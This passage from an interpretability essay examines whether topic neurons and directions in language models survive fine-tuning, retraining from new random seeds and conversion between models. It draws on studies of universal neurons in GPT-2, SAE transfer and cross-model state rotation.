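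A similar problem affects detectors. *H-Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons associated with hallucination (when a model makes things up), notes that alignment training typically changes the overall size of activations, so a fixed cutoff becomes unreliable. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on sports text and 1 on other text, and the detector uses a cutoff of 2. If fine-tuning halves these activations to 1.5 and 0.5, the neuron is still more active on sports text, but the detector misses all of it. Resetting the cutoff using the new model's activations on labelled text fixes this.

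Learned features often survive fine-tuning as well. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested whether autoencoders trained on a base model work on the chat version. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base-trained autoencoders preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as autoencoders trained on the chat model itself, apart from a small share of very large activations. They didn't work on the first Gemma 2B, where the base and chat weights differ unusually much. Comparing the weights may therefore be an easy way to predict whether units found before fine-tuning will still work afterward.

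Fine-tuning can affect topic neurons. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on political opinions, freezing the output weights of the general political neurons reduced the shift in the models' opinions on other topics, so changes to those weights must normally contribute to that shift.

### A new training run

A neuron's address loses its meaning completely when developers train a new model from scratch. A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If we swapped neurons 573 and 1078 in a layer, including their keys and value vectors, the layer would compute the same thing. The random initial weights determine each neuron's position.

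Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked whether a neuron at least has a counterpart somewhere in another model. They used five models with the design of GPT-2 medium that had the same training data but different random starts. They compared each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four, across 100 million tokens, and computed its excess correlation:

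$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between the activations of neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of model $m$. The subtraction matters because the highest of 98,304 correlations can be fairly high even if the neuron has no real counterpart. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6.

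Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5, the cutoff for calling a neuron universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. Counterparts tended to be at a similar depth. But even if all 1,253 neurons had counterparts in the same layer, we would expect fewer than one of them (1,253/4,096 ≈ 0.3) to have the same number. So we have no reason to expect (14, 1078) to have anything to do with sports in another model.

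Gurnee and colleagues see the small share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. It could also mean that models divide the same subject differently. Suppose one model has a neuron that fires on ten sports, each making up 0.2 per cent of the text, while another has a separate neuron for each sport. If the neurons are simply on or off, the correlation between the sports neuron and the football neuron would be only 0.31. Neither neuron would count as universal, although both models have clear sports neurons.

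Many of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind fires on a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires on them. But some respond to topics, including one for medical text and others for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. So a topic neuron can reappear in a new training run, even if most neurons don't.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 small models. These appear to be the same models that Gurnee and colleagues used, so this is more of an extension than an independent replication. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.7 per cent at the three-quarter point. This share depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At the later point, it was 11.3 per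 cent with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent with a cutoff of 0.6.

More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90 per cent. Their meaning may still have changed, because a neuron could have a counterpart at both points while responding to something different. Nobody appears to have followed a politics or sports neuron through training in this way.

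Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons in GPT-2 small changed its predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. I would be careful with this comparison, because the others make up about 94 per cent of the neurons, and it would be very surprising if the model could predict almost as well without them.

Differences between training runs might be larger for topics than for grammar. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different random starts. The models agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. Larger models became more similar again late in training, while small ones never did. Sports units mostly promote content words, so they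 may differ more between runs than grammar units, but the study measured predictions rather than units.

### Carrying a direction to another model

A direction may transfer between models more easily than a neuron's position. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can use another's residual stream. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". They replaced that model's internal state at "Germany" with a converted version of a second model's state at "France". The swap counted as a success if the first model then answered "Paris".

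To convert a state $z_A$ from model A for use in model B, they computed

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average states, $R$ is a rotation and $s$ is a single number that adjusts the scale. They fitted $R$ and $s$ on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models know.

The experiment covered 20 pairs of models, drawn from 12 base models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. In the median pair, the swap succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Using the model's own state for "France" succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, so the converted states did about three-quarters as well. Controls such as random rotations succeeded at most 2.2 per cent of the time. More flexible conversions rarely helped. A small trained network did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and significantly worse in 11.

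A rotation preserves the angles between directions but not their alignment with individual neurons. Suppose model A represents football as (1, 0) and tennis as (0, 1), so each has its own neuron. If model B represents them with the same directions rotated by 45 degrees, they are still perpendicular, but model B may have no single neuron for either one. This would explain how two models can have very similar representations but few matching neurons.

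The experiment is a promising sign that one could convert a sports direction for a new model instead of finding it again. But Cheng and colleagues transferred whole states for specific subjects, such as countries, rather than directions for broad topics, and they used separate facts to choose the best layers for each pair. Converting a direction also requires examples that both models handle well, and with enough sports text one could find the direction again in the new model.

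### What a dependable unit would need

A dependable sports unit should work with new prompts and at every strength an engineer plans to use. It should still work after fine-tuning, with a new cutoff or coefficient if necessary. In a new model, the search should find a unit that does the same job, though its position may differ.

The neuron for Barack Obama comes closest to meeting these requirements. It responds to most variants of his name and has the same position after instruction training. Suppressing such neurons in the instruction-trained model still has a fairly specific effect. However, recognising a person's name is much easier than recognising a topic such as politics.

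Each unit for a broad topic meets only some of the requirements. Nordfors's topic sets respond to translations as well as English text, but the evidence comes from one model. The universal medical neuron reappears in other training runs, but this doesn't show whether it can steer a model. FreeCtrl's control centres steer text to a topic from 35 different prompts, and repeating the search in LLaMA2-7B also found working vectors. These results support the search and the large sets of vectors it returns, but not any single position.

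No published study seems to have tested the same politics or sports unit under all of these changes. A good start would be to run FreeCtrl's search on the five retrained versions of GPT-2 medium. If the top "football" vectors in all five belonged to neurons that also fire on football text, we could be fairly confident that the model's design tends to produce a football neuron. Repeating the search on a fine-tuned copy of each model would show whether that neuron stays in the same place.
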